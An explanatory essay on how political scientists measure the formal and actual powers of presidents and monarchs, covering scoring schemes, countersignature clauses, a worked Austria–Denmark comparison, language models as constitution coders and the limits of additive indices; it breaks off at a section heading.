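# How to measure the formal and the actual power of heads of state

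## What is being measured: entitlement, capacity and use

A head of state is the person or body that publicly represents a country, such as a monarch or a president. The head of government leads the cabinet. In the United States one person holds both offices, while in Germany, Japan and India they are held by different people. When the offices are separate, the constitution sets out who picks ministers, blocks laws or dissolves parliament for an early election, but practice often differs. Anyone who wants to compare the power of presidents and monarchs across countries therefore has to decide whether to measure what the constitution says or what happens in practice.

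A head of state's formal and actual power can differ greatly. Morris and Hazell remark in *European Monarchies* that a stranger who read only the Danish or the Norwegian constitution would think that the monarch runs the country. Both countries are run by a prime minister and cabinet.

### Offices and systems

In a presidential system, the president is both head of state and head of government and does not need parliament's confidence to stay in office. In a parliamentary system, parliament can vote out the prime minister and cabinet, and the head of state is usually someone else, either a hereditary monarch or a president. South Africa and Botswana are unusual because their presidents hold both offices, but parliament can remove them by a vote of no confidence (Anckar 2022, *Presidents, Monarchs, and Prime Ministers*).

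The political scientist Robert Elgie defines a semi-presidential system roughly as one with a popularly elected president and a prime minister who answers to parliament. Most scholars now use his definition. Matthew Shugart and John Carey had earlier divided these systems into two types, according to whether the president can dismiss the government. Elgie's definition leaves out the president's powers, whereas Maurice Duverger's older one required "quite considerable powers", a phrase on which scholars could not agree. Elgie's definition is clearer, but the label no longer indicates how strong the president is. Ireland counts as semi-presidential, although by Elgie's own account its president had fewer constitutional powers from the late 1930s to the late 1980s than any other directly elected president. A country whose parliament elects a powerful president is classed as parliamentary, along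 with countries whose head of state is a figurehead.

Monarchies vary just as much. In a governing monarchy, such as Saudi Arabia, the monarch chooses the ministers and directs policy. In a ceremonial one, the monarch opens parliament, receives ambassadors and signs what ministers put forward. *Constitutional Monarchs in Parliamentary Democracies* (Bulmer 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, describes how ceremonial monarchy arose in Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Governing power passed gradually from the monarch to ministers who depended on parliament. This happened largely through custom, so many constitutional texts still vested executive power in the crown. Some ceremonial monarchs still have a little discretion for emergencies (called "reserve powers" in Australia and Canada), such as choosing a prime minister when no party has a majority. Otherwise,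 as Morris and Hazell put it, they have the three rights that the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot listed: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

### Three quantities

A head of state's power can mean three things. *De jure power* is what the constitution or another legal text entitles the office to do. *De facto power* is what the office holder would succeed in doing if he or she tried. *Use* is the recorded exercise of a power, such as a veto, a dismissal or a dissolution. A researcher can read de jure power from legal texts and count recorded uses, but cannot look up de facto power, because it depends on what would happen if the office holder tried to act.

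Convention is the most common reason why entitlement, capacity and use differ. A convention is a norm that political actors treat as binding although no legal text contains it, and conventions restrain the Danish and Norwegian monarchs. A dormant power is one that stays in the law but goes unused for a long time. Scoring it as zero can be a mistake, because its holder may still be able to use it. In 1975 the Australian Senate refused to pass the budget, and the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam and appointed the leader of the opposition. Bulmer writes that Kerr had the legal power to take both steps, but that Australians disputed whether convention allowed them. The dismissal took effect despite this dispute, so a score of zero for Kerr's de facto power to dismiss a prime minister would have been wrong in 1974.

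Countersignature is a legal rule that makes an act of the head of state valid only if a minister also signs it and thereby takes responsibility for it. The Spanish constitution of 1978 lists the king's formal acts and requires a second signature on nearly all of them. When the king appoints a prime minister, or dissolves a parliament that cannot produce one, the president of the lower house provides that signature. Almost the only thing the king does freely is hire and dismiss the staff of the royal household. Someone who reads only the article on appointments will credit the king with a power that another article gives to someone else. This is an error about de jure power, but in a table of scores it looks the same as a gap between law and practice.

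A hostile parliament can make a president's power ineffective without changing the constitution's text or conventions. In March 1986 the French right won a parliamentary majority, and the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, had to appoint his opponent Jacques Chirac as prime minister. That July Mitterrand refused to sign the government's decrees on privatisation. Chirac's majority then passed the measure as an ordinary law, so Mitterrand's public use of his power did not prevent the outcome he opposed.

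Personal standing has the opposite effect. Urho Kekkonen, president of Finland until the early 1980s, won 81.7% of the popular vote in 1978 with the backing of nine parties from across the political spectrum. Anckar calls Kekkonen the completely dominating figure in Finnish politics, and attributes that position largely to the vague constitution of 1919, which left an ambitious president room to stretch it. After Kekkonen resigned, the Finns began to reduce the president's powers, a slow process that was still going on four decades later. A score for Finland in 1978 therefore partly measures Kekkonen's personal standing, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of the office.

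Heads of state can also use a formal power often without having actual power over the outcome. Ceremonial monarchs sign almost every law but cannot refuse to, so counting signatures would overstate their power over legislation. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* holds that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine *whether* it occurs. A monarch who must sign does not determine whether the bill becomes law. The relevant count for assent is therefore the number of refusals, which is zero in most monarchies, and this again raises the problem of how to interpret a zero.

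### Why a capacity is not its exercise

The philosophical groundwork comes mostly from Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, republished in 2002 with a long new introduction). Morriss treats power as a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. Sugar in a dry packet is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water. Likewise, saying that a president has the power to dissolve parliament means saying what would happen if the president tried. Morriss called it the exercise fallacy to equate a power with the occasions when someone uses it, and Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, traces the term to Morriss's book.

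The American political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as A's ability to get B to do what B would not otherwise do. In their research, though, Dahl and like-minded colleagues looked at who had won contested decisions. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, draws on the philosopher Anthony Kenny to explain what is wrong with this approach. Human powers are typically two-way, meaning that a person who has everything needed to exercise one may choose not to. If a power were the same thing as its exercise, a president would lose the veto on signing a bill and regain it on rejecting the next one, which is absurd. Exercise is evidence of power, and often the best evidence available. Failure to exercise a power is much weaker evidence that someone lacks it, since they may not have wanted to act.

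Lukes had made this mistake himself in his 1974 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes his later view, that power is a potential which its holder may never realise, as a significant revision. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, argued that this admission undermined the rest of Lukes's case. But Lukes and Morriss agree that power can exist without being used, which is the point that matters for measurement.

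Kenny and Morriss also warn against the opposite error, the vehicle fallacy, which equates power with the means of power. Lukes's example is American military superiority, which did not amount to power over events in Vietnam or in Iraq after the invasion. A constitutional clause is also a means of power, so inferring a head of state's power directly from the text commits the vehicle fallacy, just as inferring it from the record of vetoes commits the exercise fallacy. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, thinks this charge goes too far. Counting resources is not a fallacy, he argues, if they are counted relative to what others hold, as the power of money depends on how much money other people have. This seems right, and it applies to constitutions too. A veto that parliament can override by a simple majority gives a president less power than one that requires two thirds, and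 both give less power when the president's opponents have the votes to override.

Morriss also distinguishes *ableness*, what someone can do under current conditions, from *ability*, what someone can do across a range of ordinary conditions. Mitterrand's ableness fell sharply in March 1986, while the ability that went with the French presidency arguably did not change. A survey about a given country in a given year is meant to measure ableness. Someone who wants to know how strong an office is needs to measure ability, perhaps by averaging over many years and several holders. Researchers who do not state which they mean may disagree about a score even when they agree on the facts.

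Parietti makes the more basic objection that nearly every definition of power is circular, because "can" only means "has the power to". This is a good criticism of the concept, but it is less of a problem for measurement, which only requires asking whether the president would succeed if they tried. The answer will always be a judgement about something that did not happen, and it can be wrong, as it would have been in Australia.

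### When others give way first

A power that is never used may be strong or defunct, and the record of its use does not show which. The record is even more misleading because people who expect a powerful actor to object will change their plans beforehand, leaving the actor no reason to act. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist writing in the 1930s, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office, who said that public opinion had forced a change of foreign policy only once. Friedrich replied that Crowe and his fellow officials spent part of almost every day working out how Parliament and the public would react to their next move. They seldom had to change a policy under pressure because they had already adjusted it.

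The number of vetoes may fall as a president grows stronger, because a parliament that takes the threat of a veto seriously drafts its bills to suit the president. If parliament does not take the threat seriously, it passes what it likes, and a weak president may then veto many bills and be overridden. A count of zero is therefore consistent both with a veto that has fallen into disuse and with one that parliament fears.

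There are ways to tell them apart, though none is conclusive. In Friedrich's formulation, if an observer can trace even one reversed decision to a person or group, that person or group probably influences many other decisions too. One successful veto ten years ago may therefore be more informative than the ten quiet years since. Lukes makes a related point in a 2025 preface published by the magazine Circus Bazaar, where he writes that a potential to dominate may secure compliance only if the holder uses coercion from time to time. A researcher can also look for bills that ministers withdrew or rewrote after hearing from the palace, or ask people who know the country well. These methods will still miss some influence. A monarch exercises Bagehot's right to warn in private meetings with the prime minister, and a minister who drops a plan after such a meeting has little reason to announce it.

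### What a score has to do

To compare many countries, researchers break the office down into items, such as the veto or the appointment of ministers, score each one, and combine the scores into a single number called an index. Anckar, for instance, takes seven questions about practice from V-Dem, a large dataset on political institutions. They cover appointing and dismissing ministers, proposing and vetoing laws, dissolving the legislature and deciding domestic policy. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, so the sum runs from 0 to 7, and dividing it by seven would give a normalised score from 0 to 1. Combining items into an index also requires a value judgement. Lukes observes that any verdict on someone's overall power depends on judging which outcomes count for more. For example, a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot.

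A good score is both reliable and valid. It is reliable if a second person applying the same rules, or the same person a year later, arrives at the same number. It is valid if the number tracks what it is supposed to measure. These two aims often conflict. Scholars can easily agree on which countries meet Elgie's definition of semi-presidentialism, so that classification is reliable, but it would be a bad measure of presidential power. Vetoes are also easy to count, but for the reasons above the count is a poor guide to de facto power. Parietti quotes Stefano Guzzini, another scholar of power, who warns that researchers who settle for the aspects of a concept that are easiest to measure may lose what made it worth studying. Expert judgement assesses capacity directly, but it is somewhat less reliable because experts differ.

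How much the difference between formal and actual power matters depends on what the score is for. Anckar studies why systems that separate the head of state from the head of government arise, change and collapse in democracies from 1850 to 2019. Anckar scores practice because a score based on constitutional text would class some figurehead monarchs with real rulers. People who draft constitutions also need a score of the text, because they write it. Bulmer advises them that unwritten conventions may be enough where everyone already understands them, but that new democracies usually need explicit rules. Sweden wrote such rules into its 1974 constitution, which moved executive power from the king to the government and gave the speaker of parliament the task of nominating a prime minister.

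Others want to know whether an office has become hollow, meaning that its holder keeps the entitlement but has lost the capacity. A low de facto score is not enough to show this, because the holder may have lost the entitlement too. The Grand Duke of Luxembourg, for example, no longer assents to laws because Luxembourg removed that power by law, so his entitlement and capacity fell together. Identifying a hollow office requires subtracting the de facto score from the de jure score, with both covering the same items on the same scale from 0 to 1.

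That requirement determines the order of work. Researchers first score the constitution, since it is public and two readers can check each other's scores, and then choose a rule for combining the items. Next, experts judge practice on matching items. The record of vetoes, appointments and dissolutions is then used to test both the constitutional scores and the expert judgements, taking anticipated reactions into account. Only after that is the gap between formal and actual power worth computing. The same steps can be tried on a post whose human holder has formal authority over decisions that an AI system prepares or makes, starting with what the rules let the holder do and then finding out what the holder is able to change.

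## Scoring the powers written in a constitution

To score constitutions, a coder asks the same questions of each one. For each question, the coder finds every relevant clause in the version in force on a chosen date, then uses a written rule to convert the wording into a numerical score.

*Cataloging the Contents of Constitutions* describes how the Comparative Constitutions Project, a research group that catalogues national constitutions written since 1789, codes each text. Two coders, usually students, independently answer more than 650 questions about the constitution and record the article each answer came from. A senior researcher settles disagreements, and later coders stay consistent by using an archive of past rulings on unclear clauses. The article references are the most useful part for outsiders, who can check whether a score rests on the right clause.

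### Ten items, scored from 0 to 4

In *Presidents and Assemblies*, Shugart and Carey (1992) devised a scheme for scoring the powers of popularly elected presidents, which many later researchers borrowed or adapted. Six of its ten items concern legislation, and four concern the cabinet and the assembly. Each item is scored from 0 to 4, so a president can score up to 24 on legislative powers and up to 16 on the other four items.

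| Item | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of a whole bill | No override | Override needs more than two thirds | Override needs two thirds | Override needs a majority of all members, or another special majority below two thirds | No veto, or a simple majority overrides |
| Veto of part of a bill | No override | Special majority overrides | Majority of all members overrides | Simple majority overrides | No partial veto |
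| Decree | Assembly cannot effectively rescind | – | Temporary decrees, few restrictions | Limited power | None, or only what the assembly delegates |
| Exclusive right to introduce some bills | Assembly cannot amend | – | Restricted amendment | Free amendment | No exclusive right |
| Budget | Assembly cannot amend | Assembly may cut but not add | President caps total spending | Assembly must fund its additions | Assembly free to amend |
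| Calling referendums | Unrestricted | – | Restricted | – | None |
| Forming the cabinet | President names it alone | Assembly confirms ministers | – | President names a premier, subject to a vote, who names the rest | Only on the assembly's recommendation |
| Dismissing the cabinet | At will | – | Restricted | Only if the assembly accepts a replacement | None |
| Censure | Assembly cannot remove ministers | – | President may answer by dissolving the assembly | Assembly must name a replacement | Unrestricted |
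| Dissolving the assembly | Unrestricted | Limits on frequency or timing | President must also face re-election | Only after censure | None |

A veto's score depends on how hard it is for the assembly to override it. The American veto scores 2 because Congress needs a two-thirds vote to override it. Nicaragua's scored 1 because half the whole membership plus one was enough. Venezuela's scored 0 because the simple majority that had passed a bill could pass it again. A partial veto still scores 1 when a simple majority can override it, because a clause that got into a bill through a trade of votes may not survive a second vote on its own.

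Decree power covers only new law that the president makes without the assembly's prior permission. Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Legislative Powers*, distinguishes it from the power to issue regulations that carry out existing laws. Nearly every executive has that second power, and some countries confusingly call these regulations decrees too. Brazil's 1988 constitution scored 4, because Shugart and Carey thought a determined president could keep reissuing a measure that Congress had rescinded. Colombia before 1991 scored 2. The whole cabinet had to agree to a decree there, but the president alone appointed and dismissed the cabinet, so Shugart and Carey regarded its consent as a minimal restraint.

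A president who can dismiss ministers at will scores 4 on dismissal. Portugal's president scored 2 after 1982 because dismissal then required a threat to democratic institutions. France scored 3 on dissolution because the president can dissolve the assembly only once a year, and Namibia scored 2 because a president who dissolves the assembly must also stand for re-election. Peru and Uruguay scored 1 because their presidents could dissolve the assembly only after it had censured ministers. Censure is a power of the assembly, so the president scores higher when that power is weaker, and scores 4 if the assembly cannot remove ministers at all.

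Some constitutions don't fit the rules, so the coder has to use judgment. In Ecuador, Congress could not override a veto of an ordinary bill but could put the bill to a binding referendum. Shugart and Carey scored this 3. They scored the budget veto 0 because the president had no effective one, then averaged the two scores to get 1.5. The blank cells in the table also suggest improvisation. Scores for decree power jump from 2 to 4, and a step on one item may not be worth the same as a step on another, which matters when someone adds up the items.

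### Yes-or-no checklists

The alternative is to ask only whether the head of state has each power. Timothy Frye and Joel Hellman used checklists in the 1990s to compare the new presidencies of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The Comparative Constitutions Project has a shorter list, which the website that publishes its constitutional texts defines in the Constitute Project's *Constitutional Indices*. It gives one point for each of seven powers:

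- initiating legislation
- issuing decrees
- initiating constitutional amendments
- declaring a state of emergency
- vetoing bills
- challenging the constitutionality of laws
- dissolving the legislature

A checklist is quick to complete, and two coders will agree more often on whether a veto exists than on how strong it is, so it is practical to score hundreds of constitutions over two centuries. *How Powerful is the U.S. President?* (Elkins 2021) uses the seven items to show that executive lawmaking power has on average doubled since 1900, and that the American president is weak compared with other presidents in the Americas. Shugart and Carey's scheme covers far fewer cases and would be laborious to extend that far.

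A checklist treats powers of very different strength as equal. A veto that nobody can override earns one point, and so does one that half the members of the legislature can override. Adding more items doesn't solve this, because a president with many trivial powers may then outscore one with a few formidable ones. A graded scale avoids the problem but requires finer judgements, and coders can disagree about each of them.

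The seven-item index also doesn't isolate the head of state's powers, because it counts a power held by any national executive, whether president, prime minister or cabinet. If a constitution moved the power of dissolution from a monarch to a prime minister, the country's score would stay the same. Elkins acknowledges that comparing single and dual executives is one of the central difficulties.

Doyle and Elgie reviewed scholars' many measures of presidential power and found problems with them. A graded scale seems better for measuring the gap between law and practice, because expert judgements of practice also come in degrees, and a head of state who can only delay a law should not get the same de jure score as one who can block it.

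### Why the label is not enough

Inferring a president's powers from the type of system would save a great deal of work. In *Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism*, Cheibub, Elkins and Ginsburg (2013) tested whether this is possible, using 401 constitutions from the Comparative Constitutions Project. They classified the texts as presidential, parliamentary or semi-presidential, using only the rules on electing the head of state and removing the government. They then recorded which of six other features each text contained: an executive veto, decree power, emergency powers, the right to initiate legislation, executive appointment of the cabinet, and legislative oversight.

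The labels predicted these features poorly. Among constitutions written after 1945, 87% of the presidential ones gave the executive a veto, but so did 63% of the parliamentary ones. The executive could initiate laws under 72% of presidential constitutions and 54% of parliamentary ones, although textbooks usually treat this power as a parliamentary trait.

Cheibub and colleagues also compared every possible pair of constitutions, 80,200 in all, and computed the share of the six features on which the two agreed. The average share was 0.68 for all pairs, 0.72 for pairs of presidential constitutions, and 0.61 for pairs of parliamentary ones. Burundi's 1981 constitution and Benin's 1979 constitution were both presidential but agreed on none of the features. Where and when a constitution was written predicted its contents better than its type did.

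This is good evidence about executives but weaker evidence about heads of state. Where a country had both a president and a prime minister, Cheibub and colleagues credited the executive with a power if either of them held it, so the scores do not show how power was divided between the two. For example, 95% of the post-war parliamentary constitutions counted as giving the executive the power to appoint the cabinet, but this figure does not show whether the head of state or the prime minister chose its members.

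Shugart and Carey score the president separately, and their results are more mixed. Most presidential systems total 12 on the four non-legislative items, so the label "presidential" predicts control over the cabinet, but it does not predict legislative powers. Venezuela's president scored 0 on legislative powers and Chile's scored 12 under the 1969 rules, although both countries were presidential. Scoring item by item is therefore worthwhile, especially for legislative powers.

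### The trouble with monarchs

Neither study is much help with monarchs. Shugart and Carey scored only popularly elected presidents. Cheibub and colleagues left out constitutional monarchies with no written provision for parliament to remove the government, such as Norway under its 1814 constitution.

The Constitutional Design Group's *Monarchy* (2008) filled part of this hole with data from the Comparative Constitutions Project. It covers 33 constitutions in force after 1944 that provide for a monarch, leaving out Commonwealth countries whose monarch lives elsewhere. The underlying survey asks how the head of state is chosen and replaced, whether he or she has immunity, and whether the office carries powers such as issuing decrees and granting pardons. The report then counts five powers:

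| Power | Constitutions | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the legislature | 29 | 88% |
| Approve legislation | 27 | 82% |
| Command the armed forces | 24 | 73% |
| Issue decrees | 22 | 67% |
| Initiate legislation | 14 | 42% |

The Constitutional Design Group expects these figures to overestimate royal power and calls its findings on powers preliminary, because a monarch's powers often depend on conditions, some in the text and some in custom, that the simple count leaves out. The count shows most modern monarchs as able to dissolve parliament, including those of Belgium, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, who do not make that decision in practice.

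Some of the missing conditions are easy to find in the texts. Six of the 24 constitutions that give the monarch military power require another body to approve its use. The Greek constitution of 1968 allowed the king to issue decrees to carry out laws and, in a separate article, decrees in urgent matters, so a single "yes" on decrees covers two very different powers. Japan's constitution denies the emperor any powers related to government but lists dissolving the lower house among the acts the emperor performs with the cabinet's advice and approval, so a coder who looks only for the word "dissolution" will count it as a power.

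### Two constitutions, scored twice

Having one coder score the same text under both rules shows how large this problem is. Austria has a popularly elected president and Denmark a hereditary monarch, and in both countries parliament can remove the cabinet. The scores below apply Shugart and Carey's ten items to the Constitute Project's English translations of the two constitutions, *Austria 1920 (reinst. 1945, rev. 2013)* and *Denmark 1953*. The scheme was not made for monarchs, but none of the ten items requires the head of state to be elected.

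If researchers ignore the clauses on advice and countersignature, they credit the head of state with every power the text assigns to the office. If they apply those clauses, they give no credit for an act that needs a minister's proposal or signature, unless the text makes an exception.

**Austria.** Under article 47, the president's signature certifies that parliament passed a law in the proper way. This is not a veto, so it scores 0 under both rules. Article 18 allows the president to issue provisional ordinances that change the law if the lower house cannot meet and delay would cause irreparable damage. This limited decree power is worth 1, but the score falls to 0 because the government must propose and countersign the ordinance. The other legislative items score 0 because the cabinet introduces bills and the budget, and parliament decides whether to hold a referendum.

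Under article 70 the president appoints the chancellor and the other ministers, with no confirming vote in parliament. This power scores 4 if one ignores the requirement that the chancellor propose the other ministers, and 1 under the closest rule if one applies it. The 1 slightly understates the president's power, because the rule assumes a vote on the premier that Austria does not hold. The president can dismiss the chancellor or the whole government without a proposal or countersignature, but needs the chancellor's proposal to dismiss a single minister, so dismissal scores 2 instead of 4. Under article 74 parliament can remove the government by a vote of no confidence, so censure scores 0.

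Article 29 allows the president to dissolve the lower house, but only once for the same reason. This restriction counts here as a limit on frequency, so the power scores 3. But article 67 requires a government proposal and a countersignature for all the president's acts unless the constitution provides otherwise. The constitution makes no exception for dissolution, so applying article 67 reduces the score to 0.

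**Denmark.** Section 22 requires royal assent within 30 days for a bill to become law, and parliament has no procedure for overriding a refusal. Read literally, this is an absolute veto, which scores 4. Section 23 allows provisional laws in an emergency when parliament cannot assemble, which scores 1. The remaining legislative items score 0.

Section 14 lets the monarch appoint and dismiss the prime minister and all other ministers, so appointment and dismissal score 4 points each. The cabinet must resign after a vote of no confidence in the prime minister unless an election follows. Section 32 lets the monarch call elections, so censure scores 2 on a literal reading. Section 32 also bars an election after a change of government until the new prime minister has appeared before parliament, so dissolution scores 3 rather than 4.

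The monarch loses all these points once the coder applies two other clauses. Under section 12, the monarch exercises authority through the ministers, and under section 14, the monarch's signature on matters of legislation and government is valid only if a minister also signs.

| Item | Austria, clauses ignored | Austria, clauses applied | Denmark, clauses ignored | Denmark, clauses applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
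| Veto of a whole bill | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Decree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other four legislative items | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forming the cabinet | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Dismissing the cabinet | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Censure | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dissolving the assembly | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total out of 40** | **12** | **3** | **18** | **0** |

Applying the clauses lowers Austria's score from 0.30 to about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, a loss of three quarters of its points, and Denmark's from 0.45 to 0. It also reverses their ranking, since the Austrian president keeps a few real legal powers and the Danish monarch has none. Without the clauses, the Danish monarch is stronger than both the Austrian president and the American president, whose scores in Shugart and Carey's book add up to 13. Much of what might look like a gap between law and practice in Denmark is therefore already in the law.

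Shugart and Carey's own total for Austria is 5, which lies between the two totals above. They gave 1 for forming the cabinet, 4 for dissolution and 0 for dismissal. They seem to have taken account of the chancellor's role in forming the cabinet but overlooked the government's role in dissolution. The 0 for dismissal is hard to reconcile with article 70. They may have followed their summary of the rules, which gives a 0 where the assembly can remove ministers, as it can in Austria. Their fuller explanation reserves the 0 for presidents who have no power of dismissal. However, they did not follow the summary for Peru, whose president got 4 for dismissal although the assembly could censure ministers.

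Applying the clauses mechanically can also overstate a president's power. Shugart and Carey discounted the Colombian cabinet's consent because the president could replace anyone who withheld it, and the same reasoning applies to Austria. A president whose chancellor refuses to propose a dissolution may dismiss the government, appoint a new chancellor and get the proposal from the new government. The new chancellor countersigns his or her own appointment, so no outgoing minister can block it. A coder who accepts this reasoning would restore the 3 points for dissolution, doubling Austria's total to 6.

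The Danish text is less clear. It requires the signature of at least one minister without specifying which, so a monarch might look for a willing signatory. But unlike the Austrian text, it contains no exception for dismissals, and a new prime minister must face parliament before an election. The score of 0 is open to dispute, but it is much closer to the meaning of the text than 18.

### Where coders go wrong

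Countersignature is one of several reasons coders can misread a constitution. Another is vague wording. In *On the Interpretability of Law*, James Melton and three colleagues measured how often coders who read the same constitution gave the same answers. They found that agreement depended mainly on features of the text, and much less on its era, language or culture. Melton (2013) adds that European constitutions are on average the hardest to interpret, which is a problem here because many ceremonial heads of state are European.

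A typical error is to score the signing of laws as a veto. A coder who did this for the Austrian president, whose signature certifies laws, would add 4 points to a total of 12. The Constitute Project is a good finding aid, but its topic tags can also mislead coders. It tags section 14 of the Danish constitution with "Head of state decree power", among other topics, but that section deals with ministers and signatures. The emergency laws are in section 23.

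A yes-or-no question cannot capture jointly held powers. In Guatemala both the president and Congress could call a referendum, so either could go around the other, and Shugart and Carey gave the president 2 instead of 4. A coder could also give half credit wherever a minister must countersign. Denmark would then score 9, which is hard to defend because half credit suits two people who must both agree, and is too generous to a monarch who has to sign what ministers put forward. It is better to record who may start the act, who must consent and whether the head of state can replace the person whose consent is needed, and then assign the number.

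Constitutions also leave some matters to ordinary law. The Comparative Constitutions Project has a separate answer code for this, so its coders don't have to guess. Luxembourg's constitution, in the version that the Constitutional Design Group used, limited the Grand Duke to the powers granted by the constitution and by special laws made under it. A score based on the constitution alone could therefore miss some of the Grand Duke's legal powers. Researchers can include such laws for every country or for none, but the scores aren't comparable if they include them for only some countries.

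Missed amendments are the most avoidable error. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* announced 81 new entries from 45 countries, of which 74 were amendments and only four were new constitutions. A coder who watches only for new constitutions will miss most changes. Austria's constitution dates from 1920, but a 1929 amendment gave the president the powers to appoint and dismiss the government. The translation scored above includes changes up to 2013 and carries a warning that later amendments exist, so anyone scoring Austria for 2026 should check the articles again.

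Scores can also become outdated when a constitution is amended. Shugart and Carey gave Brazil 4 for decrees because they understood that a decree stayed in force unless Congress voted it down. Brazil amended the article on decrees in 2001. According to Bulmer, decrees under that article lapse after 60 days unless Congress turns them into law. The president therefore needs Congress to act to keep a decree in force, so 4 looks too high for Brazil today.

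### Language models as coders

Reading hundreds of constitutions and all their amendments is slow, and language models could do much of it. No published study seems to have reported how closely the models match human coders on the powers of heads of state, so the evidence comes from similar tasks.

Weidmann, Faulborn and Garcia (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models answer V-Dem questions that country experts normally answer. The models agreed with the experts on many countries. Where they disagreed, one model consistently rated democracy too low and the other too high. Combining the two reduced the problem, but a researcher cannot know in advance which way a given model is biased. Newer models now outperform the two tested, and the questions concerned political practice, which a model must judge from what it has learned about a country. A model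 scoring a constitution can read the text itself and cite an article for a human to check.

Party manifestos are a closer comparison because the coder also works from a text. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (American Journal of Political Science, 2026) reports scores of expert quality for hundreds of dollars, where earlier projects spent millions. The models diverged from experts on decentralisation, an issue on which parties avoid putting unpopular positions in writing. Constitutions also leave some matters unstated. A model trained on descriptions of Danish politics might fill those gaps with practice and score the veto 0 without finding any clause to support it. That score would look sensible but be useless for measuring a gap between law and practice.

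*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews studies of other kinds of text. In some, models classified political messages on Twitter better than experts did, while in others they did worse than human coders. Performance depended heavily on how researchers specified the coding rules. For constitutions, the instructions would have to state whether to apply countersignature clauses, how to treat joint powers and which laws to include. Without these rules, a model could score Denmark as either 18 or 0 and still follow its instructions.

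Models may be useful sooner for finding clauses than for scoring them. In September 2025 the Comparative Constitutions Project released a tool, described in *New Topic Integration Tool Solves Core Research Challenge* (2025), that combines automated text analysis with expert judgement to collect every passage on a topic. This would help with countersignature, because the clause requiring it is often many articles away from the power it limits. Testing models' scoring directly would not be difficult, because the project already has human answers for hundreds of constitutions, with the source article for each, and a researcher could compare a model's answers and citations with them.

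## Combining item scores into one index

Austria's 3 and Denmark's 0 are each the sum of ten item scores, and scholars build almost every index of presidential power by adding up item scores. The sum is easy to check, but whether it means anything depends on how the items relate to each other.

### What adding assumes

A researcher who adds item scores assumes that all the items measure the same thing, that a point is worth the same on every item, and that one power can make up for the lack of another. For example, unrestricted power over ministers could make up for having no veto. Two invented presidents, scored on Shugart and Carey's ten items, show what can go wrong.

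| Item | President A | President B |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of a whole bill | 4 | 0 |
| Veto of part of a bill | 4 | 0 |
| Decree | 4 | 0 |
| Budget | 4 | 0 |
| Exclusive right to introduce some bills | 0 | 0 |
| Calling referendums | 0 | 0 |
| Forming the cabinet | 0 | 4 |
| Dismissing the cabinet | 0 | 4 |
| Censure | 0 | 4 |
| Dissolving the assembly | 0 | 4 |
| **Total out of 40** | **16** | **16** |

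Presidents A and B both get a normalised score of 0.40. President A can block any bill, make law by decree and set the budget, but only the assembly can appoint or remove ministers. President B can hire and fire ministers at will and call an election at any time, but has to accept whatever laws the assembly passes. A study of budget deficits that used these scores would treat the two presidents as identical, although only A has a say over the budget.

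Few real presidents have such lopsided powers, but presidents with the same total score often have different powers. On the Comparative Constitutions Project's checklist of seven powers, a score of 3 can come from 35 different combinations.

Powers also affect each other's value, as dismissal and dissolution do in Austria, and simple addition does not capture this. Morgenstern, Polga-Hecimovich and Shair-Rosenfield describe a related problem in *Tall, Grande, or Venti*. The American president scores low on comparative indices, but specialists on the United States find that its presidents are very able to carry out their agendas. The three argue that presidents with weak formal powers reinforce them by other means, and that presidents gain less from doing so as their formal powers rise. If they are right, a ten-point difference between two constitutions overstates the difference in the two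 presidents' actual power.

### Fortin's test

Scholars used additive indices for about twenty years without testing whether the items measured one thing. Fortin (2012) tested this in *Measuring presidential powers*. She pooled Shugart and Carey's scores with those that Frye, Hellman and Tucker had compiled for post-communist countries, and ran a factor analysis on the ten items.

Factor analysis uses the correlations between items to find a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for them. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. An eigenvalue above 1 means that the factor accounts for more variation than a single item does, and researchers often use this as the threshold for keeping a factor. If Shugart and Carey's division was right, the six legislative items should have grouped under one factor and the four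 items on the cabinet and assembly under another.

Doyle and Elgie (2014) report in *Maximizing the Reliability of Cross-National Measures of Presidential Power* that seven of the ten items in Fortin's analysis fell on a single factor with an eigenvalue above 1, with no sign of a separate legislative factor. The data therefore supported neither a total of all ten items nor the two subtotals. Fortin also objected that very different mixtures of powers can produce the same total, that some items affect the totals much more than others, and that the indices omit powers that might matter. She concluded that the indices have "limited validity" and doubts that they help researchers distinguish presidential, semi-presidential and parliamentary systems.

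The factor analysis is perhaps less damaging than it looks, because the parts of a total don't have to be correlated. A family's wealth is the sum of its house, savings and shares, even if families with large houses tend to own few shares. A president's power could be a similar sum, and low correlations between items would then only show that constitutions combine powers in different ways. But houses and shares can both be valued in money, while nobody has a common unit for a veto and the right to dismiss ministers. Fortin's objection to equal totals is therefore harder to answer than her factor analysis.

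Doyle and Elgie accept Fortin's analysis but draw a different conclusion. They argue that most concepts in social science, including voter turnout, social equality and corruption, have the same problem, and that researchers measure them anyway. Instead of designing another set of items, they pooled the existing scores so that the judgement of many scholars would make each country's number more reliable. This is reasonable, but it does not answer her main point, because an average of several totals is still a total, and Presidents A and B would still come out equal.

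### Pooling twenty-eight measures

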